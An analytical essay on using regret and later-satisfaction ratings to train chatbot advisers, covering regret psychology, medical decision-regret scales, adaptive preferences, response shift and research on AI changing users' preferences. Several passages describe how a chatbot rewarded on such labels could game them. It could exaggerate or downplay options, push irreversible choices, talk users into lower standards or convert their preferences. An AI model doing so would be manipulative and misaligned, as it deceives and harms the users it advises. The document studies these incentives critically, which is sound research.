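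The two psychologists suggested several reasons for this pattern in a 1995 paper, which Richardson and Gilovich (2023) summarise in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*. One is that people do more to repair bad actions than failures to act. Someone who hates her new job can look for another, but someone who turned down a job twenty years ago can seldom get it back.

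People also talk themselves into accepting what they have done. In *Commission, Omission and Dissonance Reduction* (Gilovich, Medvec and Chen, 1995), participants chose one of three boxes, one of which supposedly held a grand prize. The experimenter opened one of the other two, revealed a modest prize, and offered to swap the participant's box for the remaining one. Everyone ended up with a modest prize whether or not they swapped. Those who had swapped put a higher monetary value on it than those who had kept their first box, presumably because they had more regret to reduce.

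Meanwhile, the reasons for not acting fade. A woman who didn't apply to medical school because she was afraid of failing may, at fifty, find that fear hard to understand, and then her decision seems to have had no justification. The benefits she imagines, such as grateful patients, can also keep growing, because she has no experience as a doctor to correct them. Papé and Martinez (2017), in *Past and future regret and missed opportunities*, point out that the harm done by an action is already known and therefore limited, while the good things that might have followed from an untaken path are unlimited.

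### Wistful or miserable?

Kahneman accepted that people look back on missed chances, but he argued in 1995 that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful, such as regret about never having learned the piano. On this view, the pain of a bad action fades, and what remains is a common but mild sadness about missed chances.

Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman then ran three studies together, published as *Varieties of regret* (1998). They found that regrets about actions mostly involve "hot" emotions. Regrets about inaction can be wistful, as Kahneman had said, but they can also involve despair, which supported his opponents. If a survey's only question is "How much do you regret this?", someone who is fondly sad about the piano and someone who despairs at having stayed in a bad marriage may give the same score. Asking how much the regret still troubles them would help to distinguish the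 two.

People's most lasting regrets may depend less on whether they acted than on who they hoped to become. In six studies, Davidai and Gilovich (2018, *The ideal road not taken*) found that people's most enduring regrets were more often about failing to be the person they ideally wanted to be than about failing to be the person they thought they ought to be. One reason is that people act sooner to make up for neglected duties. A man who missed his sister's wedding apologises within the week, but he can put off writing his novel for decades without anyone complaining. An early survey would therefore pick up advice that led him to neglect his sister, but probably not advice that led him to neglect the novel. Regretting the novel at seventy doesn't show that he would have written a good one or enjoyed writing it.

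### What the replications found

*Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021; published by Yeung and Gilad Feldman in 2022) repeated four of the 1994 studies online with 988 people. In two of these studies, participants compared a fictional person who had changed course with one who had not. The table shows approximate percentages converted from the published effect sizes for these two studies.

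| Fictional person with more regret | 1994 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| First scenario, short term: the one who changed | 76% | 62% |
| First scenario, long term: the one who did not | 64% | 58% |
| Second scenario, short term: the one who changed | 76% | 62% |
| Second scenario, long term: the one who did not | 62% | 55% |

The pattern held in both scenarios but was weaker, and the long-term majorities were small. A third study, of whether people regret actions or inactions more, also held up, though the majority for inaction fell from about 75 to 63 percent. The study first done at the bus stops and laundromats did not replicate, as people who thought about their own regrets showed no clear preference in either period. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classifies the overall result as mixed.

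The failure is a problem because that study is the closest of the four to a real follow-up survey. When people judge fictional characters, they may be repeating the popular belief that we end up regretting the things we didn't do. Yeung suggests that the results may differ because "action" had different meanings. The scenarios compared changing with not changing, while the questions about people's own lives compared doing something with not doing it.

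Richardson and Gilovich repeated the same study at a museum of psychology in Chicago. Visitors wrote down their biggest regret about an action and their biggest regret about an inaction, either from the last few days or from their whole life, and hung the card on one of two pegs to show which they regretted more. Among 2,600 visitors, 58 percent regretted the action more when they considered the last few days, and 51 percent did when they considered their whole life. The difference between actions and inactions was smaller over the longer period, but inactions did not become the more common choice. They call this a partial replication.

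They suspect that many of the visitors were young, because the museum attracts families, and even over their whole lives, young people have had little time to start regretting missed chances. Pink's description of his survey in Behavioral Scientist's *What Is the Power of Regret?* fits this explanation. People in their twenties had about as many regrets about actions as about inactions, while people in their thirties and older had more regrets about inactions.

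None of these studies tracked the same regret over time. The Ithaca and Chicago studies compared recent regrets with lifelong ones, which can differ in seriousness as well as age. Someone's worst action of the past week may be sending a rude email, which is less serious than never pursuing a career. The best-supported part of the theory is that actions weigh more heavily soon after a decision than later. A complete reversal is plausible for some people and some decisions, but the evidence for it comes mainly from judgments about fictional characters and from surveys in which older people name a single regret.

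### A bold suggestion and a cautious one

Suppose a chatbot advises two similar groups of office workers. It tells one group to leave and start a business, and the other to stay. The two suggestions are equally good, in that half of each group ends up disappointed and every disappointed person has lost out by the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 100, a disappointed leaver starts with a regret of 60, which halves every five years. A disappointed stayer starts with 30, which halves only every forty years. If everyone else reports no regret, the group averages are:

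| Time since the disappointment | Bold suggestion | Cautious suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 30 | 15 |
| A year | 26 | 15 |
| Twenty years | 2 | 11 |

The order reverses after nearly six years, even though nobody's regret has grown. A model trained on the one-year survey would learn to recommend staying. That advice could disappoint 88 percent of the people who followed it and still score better than bolder advice that disappointed half.

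The twenty-year survey replaces the bias towards caution with a bias towards boldness, and neither bias depends on which advice was better. By then, even a bold suggestion that disappointed everyone would have an average regret of 4 and would look better than the cautious one. These figures are invented, and the replications suggest that real differences are considerably smaller. But developers will rarely wait even a year, so they are likely to encounter the bias towards caution. The phone users who rated their regret at eight each evening are an extreme case of early follow-up, while researchers who study regret about surgery sometimes wait years.

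People surveyed early may judge bold advice leniently, even if it has gone badly so far. *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (2026) reports nine studies of people who had made a choice for a good reason and then met a temporary setback, such as a fall in the price of shares that might recover. These people regretted the result less than people who had not been responsible for the decision, because they justified their choice to themselves and expected things to improve. This held whether they had switched to a new option or stayed with the old one. The difference shrank once the bad result was final or the rejected option had clearly turned out better. A new business owner who is losing money in her first year may therefore rate the advice to start the business more favorably than she will after closing it.

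It makes more sense to time a survey by events than by the calendar. A developer could ask about a new business once it has had a fair chance to succeed or fail, then ask again some years later. If the answer changed, the developer could treat neither rating as reliable on its own. It would also help to record whether the advice was to change or to stay. If people who left their jobs and people who stayed had suffered equal losses of income but still differed in their regret after a year, the developer could estimate the bias and subtract it. The correction would be rough, because income leaves out much of what people want from work. Comparing advice to change only with other advice to change would avoid the need for a correction, but the model wouldn't learn when to recommend staying.

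### Options that leave no record

The example assumed that disappointed people who stayed in their jobs know what they missed, but often they don't. Starting a business leaves evidence that could prompt a survey, such as accounts, customers or a bankruptcy, but nothing would prompt a survey of someone who stayed in her job about the business she never started. If the chatbot didn't mention the idea, she also has no answer about it to rate.

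Suppose an apprenticeship would have suited 300 of a chatbot's 1,000 users, but the chatbot never mentioned apprenticeships, and none of the 300 reports regret. The data would look the same if an apprenticeship had suited nobody, so the lack of reported regret doesn't show that the chatbot was right to leave the option out. Training on those data wouldn't teach a model to suggest apprenticeships, and without suggestions there would be no new evidence about whether they suit users.

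People may not regret passing up an option, even one they have seen, if nothing draws their attention to it. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues had people bet on one of 36 numbers, and in some games the researchers first labelled a few numbers "hot". Losing players regretted their choice more when a hot number they hadn't picked won than when no numbers had been labelled. The more numbers the researchers labelled, the weaker the regret became. In a second game, people felt more regret when they had first drawn up a shortlist. Users of a chatbot that offers three career options may therefore report more regret than users of one that offers a single option, even though they were better informed. Some people also avoid learning how the alternatives turned out. In The University Record's *'Experience regret fully' to change for the better, Landman says*, the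 psychologist Janet Landman describes research in which people with low self-esteem preferred choices that gave no such feedback.

Developers can ask people directly, as the museum did, whether there is something they didn't do and now wish they had. This produces labels that would otherwise be missing, but they are likely to be exaggerated. Sanchez (2022) reports in *New psychology research uncovers a "hidden source" of regret* that Feiler and Müller-Trede found that people overestimate options they passed up, and that seeing how those options turned out can reduce regret. For example, a user who wishes she had opened a café is comparing her real job with an imagined café, and leaving out costs such as rent.

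People who opened cafés know about the rent, so their ratings are probably better evidence of what she missed than her own regret. But she may have stayed in her job because she isn't the kind of person who opens a café, in which case their ratings may not reflect how she would have felt.

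## What has medicine learned from measuring decision regret?

Medical researchers have used regret questionnaires for more than twenty years, mostly for choices that a doctor can't settle by looking at survival rates. *When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment* (Selby, Aquina and Pawlik, 2020) discusses a fictional patient, Ms S, who has early breast cancer. She can have the whole breast removed, which usually avoids radiotherapy, or only the tumour, followed by five or six weeks of radiotherapy. Her chance of survival is the same either way. She dislikes the idea of radiation and chooses to have the breast removed. The operation goes well, but she later wishes she had kept the breast.

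Selby and colleagues call such a decision preference-sensitive, meaning that more than one option is medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. Doctors are supposed to make these decisions with their patients, and asking patients about regret seemed a natural way to check whether doctors had done this well.

### Five statements

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) could not find a tested questionnaire for measuring decision regret, so in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* they tested one with five statements. The patient thinks of a particular decision and answers each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Agreeing with the second or fourth statement indicates regret, so the researcher reverses those answers by subtracting them from 6. The researcher then converts each answer to a score from 0 to 100 by subtracting 1 and multiplying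 by 25, and averages the five to get the patient's regret score.

| Statement, in short | Answer | After reversal | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was right | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| I regret the choice | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| I would choose the same again | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| The decision was wise | 3 | 3 | 50 |

The mean answer is 2.2 and the regret score is 30. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016) count 30 or more as "moderate to strong regret" in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*. Yet this patient thinks the decision was right, would make it again and says she doesn't regret it. She is only undecided about whether it was wise. If she had agreed that it was, she would have scored 25, which counts as mild regret. A patient scores zero only by picking the most favourable answer to all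 five statements.

The reversed statements make it easy to spot patients who tick the same box for every statement, because their answers contradict each other. A patient who strongly agrees with everything still looks regretful, since she scores 40 instead of 0. The scoring is easy to get wrong. PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, an entry in a catalogue of research questionnaires, omits both the reversal and the division by five. Following its scoring instructions literally would give a patient with no regret 200 points and the most regretful patient possible 300.

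Brehaut and colleagues gave the five statements to four groups of patients who had faced different decisions. Patients' answers were consistent across the statements (0.81 to 0.92 out of 1). Patients with more regret were less satisfied with the decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and rated their quality of life slightly lower (−0.25 to −0.27). These results show that the scale measures something coherent, but they don't show that patients with high scores chose badly.

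### Who regrets medical decisions?

Most patients report little regret. Becerra-Perez and colleagues reviewed 59 studies. In the 44 that gave average scores, the mean of those averages was 16.5. In the 14 that counted patients with a score of zero, the share ranged from 14 to 98 percent and averaged 59 percent. They later analysed the answers of 258 patients whom researchers had telephoned two weeks after a consultation with a Canadian family doctor. The average score was 11.7. Forty-three percent scored zero, 45 percent had mild regret and 12 percent had moderate to strong regret.

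The best predictor of regret was decisional conflict, or how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported a patient felt when making the decision. Among patients with substantial conflict, 22 percent later had moderate to strong regret, compared with 9 percent of the others. But most patients did not have substantial conflict, and they made up 17 of the 28 who had that much regret. Regret was also higher among less educated patients and those over 60, although the earlier review had found that age and education seldom predict it. Szproch and Maguire reviewed 72 studies of cancer patients and found that regret was associated with physical health, the type of treatment and unsatisfactory decision-making.

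Some studies measure conflict and regret at the same time, which makes the link between them look stronger than it is. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors* warns that lingering doubt about a decision is hard to distinguish from regret. The Canadian researchers avoided this problem by asking about conflict immediately after the consultation.

Trained coders also scored recordings of the consultations for how well each doctor had involved the patient. These scores had no detectable relation to regret. Moderate to strong regret affected 12 percent of patients whose doctors scored above 25 out of 100 and about 11 percent of the rest. Most doctors scored poorly, so the study had few good consultations to compare with the bad ones. Still, the result is some evidence against grading advisers by their clients' regret.

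### Prostate cancer

Men whose prostate cancer has not spread can often choose between surgery, radiotherapy and active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if necessary. *Decision regret in men living with and beyond nonmetastatic prostate cancer* notes that when the options offer similar long-term survival, patients have to weigh very different side effects.

Wallis and colleagues studied treatment-related regret in 2,072 American men five years after they were diagnosed with localized prostate cancer (The ASCO Post, *Study Examines Treatment-Related Regret Among Men With Localized Prostate Cancer*).

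| Treatment | Men | Share with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1,136 | 16% |
| Radiotherapy | 667 | 11% |
| Active surveillance | 269 | 7% |

The men chose their own treatments, so the groups differed from the start. After adjusting for those differences, Wallis and colleagues found that the odds of regret were 2.4 times as high after surgery as under surveillance. The difference in regret between radiotherapy and surveillance could have been due to chance.

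People tend to regret action more than inaction, at least early on, which might explain why men regretted surveillance less. But once the researchers adjusted for the men's physical function after treatment, the choice of treatment no longer predicted regret. Loss of sexual function did predict it, but loss of the other functions they measured did not. Surgery therefore probably led to more regret mainly because it impaired sexual function.

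Disappointed expectations mattered even more. Among the 190 men who found the side effects much worse than expected, 48 percent had regret, compared with 10 percent of the others. Among those who found the treatment much less effective than expected, 71 percent had regret, compared with 13 percent of the others, though only 31 men were this disappointed with its effectiveness.

This finding is a problem for training an adviser on regret, because a doctor can reduce disappointment either by preventing side effects or by telling patients to expect worse ones. If patients have been too optimistic, the warning is honest and useful. But a chatbot rewarded for low regret in later ratings could go further and make every option sound worse than it is, whereas immediate ratings encourage it to promise too much.

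The size of the effect is uncertain because the men judged their expectations in retrospect. A man who is unhappy with his operation may come to believe he was promised more than he was. Disappointment also accounts for only part of the regret. Based on the percentages, roughly 160 of about 250 men with regret had not found the side effects much worse than expected. Many men evidently thought the operation was worth it even when the results disappointed them. In *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, a study of 419 men in Germany and Austria, 54 percent said a year after surgery that their erectile function was worse than expected, yet the average regret score was only 9.

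### Better-informed patients, similar regret

If regret came mostly from poorly informed choices, better information should reduce it. Researchers have tested this with decision aids, which describe the options, give evidence about their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters to them. The latest review of these aids by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, although each trial measured only some of the outcomes.

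| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0–100) | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice that fits the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed (0–100) | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Regret (0–100) | 1.2 points lower, possibly by chance | 22 |

The reviewers have high certainty in all of these results except the one about values, where their certainty is moderate. They conclude that decision aids make no difference to regret.

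Average regret may change too little to show the improvement. Suppose that without an aid, 20 percent of patients make a choice that doesn't suit them and have an average regret of 30, while everyone else averages 12. The overall average is 15.6. If an aid halves the number of unsuitable choices, the average falls to 13.8, a drop of 1.8 points. The review's margin of error runs from a drop of 3.05 points to a rise of 0.59, so the trials can't rule out an effect of that size. A developer who compared two chatbots by average regret could likewise miss that one gave half as much unsuitable advice as the other.

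Information might not reduce regret at all, because a well-informed man who chooses surgery faces the same risk of side effects as a badly informed one. He also knows more about the treatments he turned down, and may feel more responsible for the result. Selby and colleagues cite studies in which men with prostate cancer who had been less involved in the decision regretted it less, but Wallis and colleagues found less regret among men who had participated more. None of these studies randomly assigned men to be more or less involved, so personality or the doctor's manner could explain both results.

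The trials cast doubt on the idea that decisional conflict causes regret. Conflict predicts regret well, but decision aids reduced conflict without a clear reduction in regret. In *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, women who received the aid likewise had less conflict afterwards than the control group but about as much regret. Perhaps hard decisions and anxious temperaments produce both. If so, a chatbot that learned to make users feel sure of themselves would make conflict less useful for predicting regret without reducing the regret itself.

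### Disputes about the score

When most people score near zero on the scale, comparing their scores provides little information. In *Women's Experiences and Preferences for Service Delivery of Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing*, the average score was 3.17 and nobody reached 50. If 59 percent of patients score zero, as in the average study, two patients picked at random will both score zero 35 percent of the time, and a tie gives a reward model nothing to learn from. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a high score. The German and Austrian study of prostate surgery used a threshold of 10, which a man reaches by giving the second most favourable answer to two of the five questions and the most favourable answer to the other three.

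A more basic objection is that the score combines different complaints. Selby and colleagues distinguish regret about the outcome, the option chosen and the process of choosing. Suppose one patient decided carefully but suffered a rare complication. She strongly agrees that the choice did her a lot of harm and gives the most favourable answer to every other question, so she scores 20. A second patient felt rushed but came to no harm. She disagrees that the decision was wise, only mildly agrees that it was right, and gives the most favourable answer to the rest. She also scores 20, although only the second patient has a reason to complain about the doctor.

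Wallis and colleagues see this breadth as an advantage, describing regret as an "integrative, patient-centered measure" that takes in side effects, control of the cancer and anxiety. That is a good reason to use regret to measure how a treatment has affected people overall, but an adviser who wants to improve needs to know which part went wrong. Asking earlier can help. In *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality*, researchers asked people, before their results were in, whether they regretted their choice of screening test. They reasoned that any regret was more likely to concern the decision process because there was no result yet to regret. Asking then also prevents outcome bias.

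Low scores may understate patients' regret. After an irreversible operation, patients have a strong motive to persuade themselves that they chose well, much as people who had swapped boxes in the experiment by Gilovich, Medvec and Chen valued their modest prize more highly. This effect seems limited, because in the prostate figures surgery produced the most regret even though it can't be undone. Patients may also hide their regret. Becerra-Perez and colleagues suspect that some participants gave favourable answers by telephone to protect their relationship with their doctor.

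Asking people about regret can also cause it. Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*, describe a breast cancer patient who felt regret because researchers asked her about it. They want clearer definitions and better questions. A company that sent regret surveys to millions of users would therefore have to consider whether the surveys were causing some of the distress they recorded.

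Researchers also measure regret at very different times. The Canadian patients answered after two weeks, those in most earlier studies after one month to a year, and those studied by Wallis and colleagues after five years. Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn reviewed the existing regret questionnaires in 2011, and Becerra-Perez and colleagues credit them with the idea that immediate and delayed regret may be separate. A patient can regret being hurried as soon as she leaves the clinic, but she can't regret a side effect until it appears, which might be in the second year.

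Regret can be worth measuring even if it doesn't identify bad decisions. Selby and colleagues accept that a good decision can lead to regret and that a bad one may not. They advise doctors who have a regretful patient to review whether they explained the alternatives in their conversation and whether the patient made up her own mind. Becerra-Perez and colleagues consider regret important partly because it is associated with lower satisfaction with care and poorer quality of life. Regret may also affect behaviour, since people in the colorectal study who regretted their choice of test were less likely to keep up with screening over four years.

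### From the clinic to the chatbot

The easiest practice for developers to borrow is naming the decision in the question. "Do you regret switching to a fixed-rate mortgage?" is a better question than "How do you feel about your conversation on 3 May?" Developers can also keep the full range of scores instead of only the share above a threshold. They could improve on the prostate studies by asking users what they expect at the time of the advice, instead of reconstructing those expectations years later.

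The Decision Regret Scale would make a poor label for a reward model because none of its five statements mentions the adviser. A developer would have to add separate questions about whether the advice was accurate, complete and suited to the user. OHRI, the Ottawa hospital research institute that distributes the scale, also forbids profiting from the statements or changing them beyond naming the decision, according to the terms of use on its *Decision Regret Scale* page. A company training a commercial chatbot might therefore need permission.

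Other practices depend on things that clinics have and chatbot companies mostly lack. PhenX Toolkit advises using the scale only for a single, distinct decision and calls a treatment plan or a drawn-out diagnosis a poor fit. An operation has a date and an entry in the patient's records. Someone who talks to a chatbot about her marriage for three months may never make a decision to ask about, and if she does, the company may not know. A surgeon also usually knows which alternatives were reasonable, but nobody has established the reasonable alternatives to most chatbot advice.

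Clinical researchers also work hard to get answers. The Canadian team recruited patients in the waiting room, telephoned them two weeks later and got usable data for 258 of the 276 who agreed to take part. A company could do something similar with a small panel of volunteers who report a decision when they make it, say what they expect from it, and agree to a telephone call once the results are known.

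## Can later satisfaction come from adaptation or influence?

A patient who reports no regret five years after an operation may have chosen well, or she may have got used to the result, and her regret score would be the same either way. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. If a chatbot had advised the fox to give up on the grapes, he would now rate that advice highly because he no longer wants them.

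In Elster's account, the fox comes to want less without deciding to or noticing the change, whereas a Stoic or a Buddhist deliberately trains himself to have fewer desires.

Suppose a dancer injures her knee, follows a chatbot's advice not to have an operation, and is happy with that advice two years later. Her knee may have healed, or she may have taught classes while injured and discovered that she prefers teaching. In both cases, her rating is good evidence about the advice. But she may instead have accepted that she would never perform again and stopped dwelling on it, which is to her credit rather than the chatbot's. Or she may have come to believe that dancing was never much fun, without noticing that she began to think so when she could no longer do it. One rough test is whether she would go back to performing if she could. She would probably want to if she had only talked herself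 out of enjoying dance, whereas she would carry on teaching if she had really come to prefer it.

### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that contentment under deprivation is poor evidence of welfare. People who have always been poor, or women who grew up expecting little, may learn to want only what they can realistically get. They then report little dissatisfaction, and a government that relied on their reports would conclude that they needed little help. Sen and Nussbaum proposed looking instead at what people are able to do, such as eat properly, read and move about freely. Their argument also applies to hindsight labels, because a chatbot could earn high ratings from its poorest users by teaching them to hope for less.

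Other philosophers have defended adapted preferences. Donald Bruckner argued that many of them are rational. Someone who at thirty gives up on becoming a professional footballer and grows to love coaching has adjusted to his options, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. For Bruckner, the test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection.

Serene Khader pointed out that deprived people often make reasonable bargains. A woman who eats last may want more food as much as anyone but need to keep the goodwill of the relatives she depends on. An observer who takes her behaviour as a sign of low expectations has misunderstood it. Khader wanted outsiders to talk to such people about their reasons instead of assuming that they cannot judge their own interests.

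Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objected to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptation. Someone who assumes that disability must make life worse can explain away every favourable report, so no report could count against the assumption. It is also disrespectful to treat disabled people as unreliable witnesses to their own lives when everyone else gets the benefit of the doubt. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, considers the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, and argues that neither supports a blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgments.

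These replies make a convincing case against discounting a whole group's ratings, but they don't show that every favourable rating is accurate. A woman who has used a wheelchair for twenty years knows better than anyone whether she values her life, but she has to guess how it compares with the life she would otherwise have led. Her satisfaction also doesn't settle what other people owe her, since she may still need a ramp to get into a building.

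### Photographs that students could not exchange

People also adjust in small matters, and researchers can produce this adjustment experimentally. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught 64 Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student printed two personally meaningful pictures and had to give one up, supposedly for an archive in England. Some could swap the pictures during the next few days, and the others could not. Some students in each group predicted how much they would like the picture they had kept, and the rest reported how much they liked it.

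Preference for the kept picture grew more among students who couldn't swap it than among those who could. The researchers excluded the only student who had asked to swap. The difference remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had expired, but by then it was only marginally significant. The students who made predictions expected no difference.

Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment with 60 students, who ranked nine art posters and took home either their third or their fourth choice. They learned only afterwards whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, only the students who couldn't exchange the poster ranked it higher than before. These two groups had only 14 and 15 students, and the difference between them barely reached statistical significance. When the researchers described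 the experiment to 89 other students, 66 percent said they would rather be in the group that could exchange.

*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) reports that earlier research consistently linked reversible decisions with lower satisfaction and more regret. Three studies in *Reversible decisions* (2013) suggest that this is because the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one come to mind more easily after a final choice, while people who can still reverse their choice tend to think of the chosen option's faults.

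The effect is not universal. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes a poster experiment in which people who usually settle for a good enough option were happier with a final choice, while people who always look for the best were happier when they could change their minds. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020) found in *Reversibility* that being able to reverse a decision lowers satisfaction when people choose based on quality rather than taste.

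The risk for developers is that a chatbot learns to recommend choices people can't undo. Suppose everyone with a refundable hotel booking gives it four stars, including the one guest in ten who finds a problem and moves elsewhere. With a non-refundable booking, nine guests in ten adapt and give 4.5 stars, while the tenth is stuck and gives 1.5. The non-refundable booking averages 4.2 stars, so the chatbot learns to recommend it. Labels based on cancellations would favour it even more, because few people cancel a booking when they can't get a refund.

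Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what the extra half star means. The nine guests may enjoy the hotel more, or they may just be judging it less strictly.

### When the standard behind a rating changes

Suppose a keen hiker rates her health 7 out of 10. A year later, after a serious illness, she rates it 7 again. Before the illness, a 10 meant being able to walk in the mountains all day, and now it means a day without pain. By her old standard, her present health would be a 4. Someone who compared only the two ratings would conclude that the illness made no difference.

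Health researchers call this response shift. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* distinguishes three forms. The hiker's shift is recalibration, a change in a person's internal standard. If she had come to care less about fitness and more about friendship, that would be reprioritization, a change in values. Reconceptualization is a change in a person's idea of what makes a good quality of life.

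Recalibration seems common. *Response shifting* reviews 14 interview-based studies of patients, ten of which reported evidence of it. Many patients compared themselves with people in poorer health. Some lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment, which sounds more like deliberate acceptance than like deciding that something they couldn't have wasn't worth wanting.

The usual way to detect recalibration is the "then-test". After rating her present health, the patient rates her earlier health again, by the standard she uses now. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a study of patients who had surgery for glioma, a type of brain tumour, a nurse told them not to remember and copy their old answers but to judge their earlier health afresh. If the hiker's whole scale has moved by three points, she now gives her earlier health a 10:

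| Calculation | Hiker's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent change: later rating minus original rating | 7 − 7 | 0 |
| Recalibration: then-test minus original rating | 10 − 7 | 3 |
| Adjusted change: later rating minus then-test | 7 − 10 | −3 |

The then-test shows the three-point loss only if the hiker remembers her earlier health correctly. If she has forgotten how fit she was and rates her earlier health an 8, the measured loss shrinks to one point, and the scores alone don't show the error.

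*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* illustrates the problem with an imaginary patient called Bill, who sees his doctor six months after a prostate operation. Bill rates his health 5 out of 10. He thinks it was 9 six months ago and that he told the doctor 6 at the time, but the rating in the doctor's file is 3. His health has improved by two points compared with the rating on file, or worsened by four compared with the 9 he now estimates. When the doctor reads out the old notes, Bill remembers how anxious he had been.

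In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, researchers used the then-test after knee-ligament surgery. They knew of no valid way to separate a changed standard from a faulty memory, and they counted only shifts of at least a tenth of the scale as meaningful. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* explains that someone calibrating an instrument can compare it with a standard of known accuracy, but people who rate their own lives are their own standard.

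Response shift does little harm when one person compares two answers on the same day, because she applies the same standard to both. It matters more when labels come from people who followed different advice. Suppose advice A leaves people at 4 by their old standard, but they adjust and report 7. Advice B leaves similar people at 6 with no need to adjust, and they report 6. A reward model will learn that A is better. That would be right if the people who followed A now feel as good as a 7 used to feel, but wrong if they have only changed what the numbers mean. Questions about concrete facts, such as how far someone can walk without resting, depend much less on the person's standard and could help a developer tell which has happened.

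### Satisfying people or changing them

The hiker's standard changed because of her illness. An AI system could also change a person's standard, and training on later satisfaction could reward it for doing so. If the chatbot falsely tells the television shopper that a set has 8K resolution, she finds out at home and lowers her rating. If it instead persuades her that nobody needs 8K, she may stay happy with a set that fails her original requirement. The persuasion may be good advice, since she might not see the difference from her sofa, but her later rating would be equally high if it were a way to sell her the wrong television.

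Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function, which gives the value of taking action a in state s. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and the value of each step, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on which θ one uses to judge it (s′ is the state that follows). Over H steps, a developer could add up the values in several ways, including these:

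- initial reward: judge every step by θ₀, the person's state at the start
- real-time reward: judge each step by θ_t, her state at that moment
- final reward: judge every step by θ_H, her state at the end

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now values each showing at −100, but once converted he values it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the totals are:

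| Times shown | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

Hindsight labels correspond most closely to final reward, in the last column, which leaves out Bob's first objection, so converting him yields a net gain immediately. Real-time reward includes that objection, so converting him yields a net gain only from the third showing. Carroll and colleagues call final reward a "carte blanche for influence incentives".

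We can't tell from the mathematics whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make it seem desirable. For example, Bob might hate his first piano lessons and later be grateful for them.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that in simple settings where a person can change only once and permanently, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her if doing so raises, even slightly, the average real-time reward it can get from her. For instance, if changing her loses 20 points of reward but then gains one point a week, the gains outweigh the loss after 20 weeks. A system that plans only one step ahead would leave her alone in that case, but it would still choose clickbait, which earns reward immediately and disappoints people later.

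### Experiments on changing preferences

Since then, several large experiments have tested whether chatbots change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered a language model's internal activations to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The warmer versions told jokes, claimed to have feelings and shared supposed personal details. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

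In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, this lead had shrunk to 4 points. Immediate ratings therefore overstated how much people would like the warm versions later, which supports using hindsight labels. But users of the warmer versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster, especially in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health. After a month, a developer would find more reason to build a warm chatbot by asking users whether they would miss it than by asking how engaging it was.

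Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. The shift also occurred among people who had asked for a person.

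Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day, because an answer given straight after a conversation may not last. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent, and the share who would choose a person fell from 82.6 to 72.3 percent (people could choose both). Both shares barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

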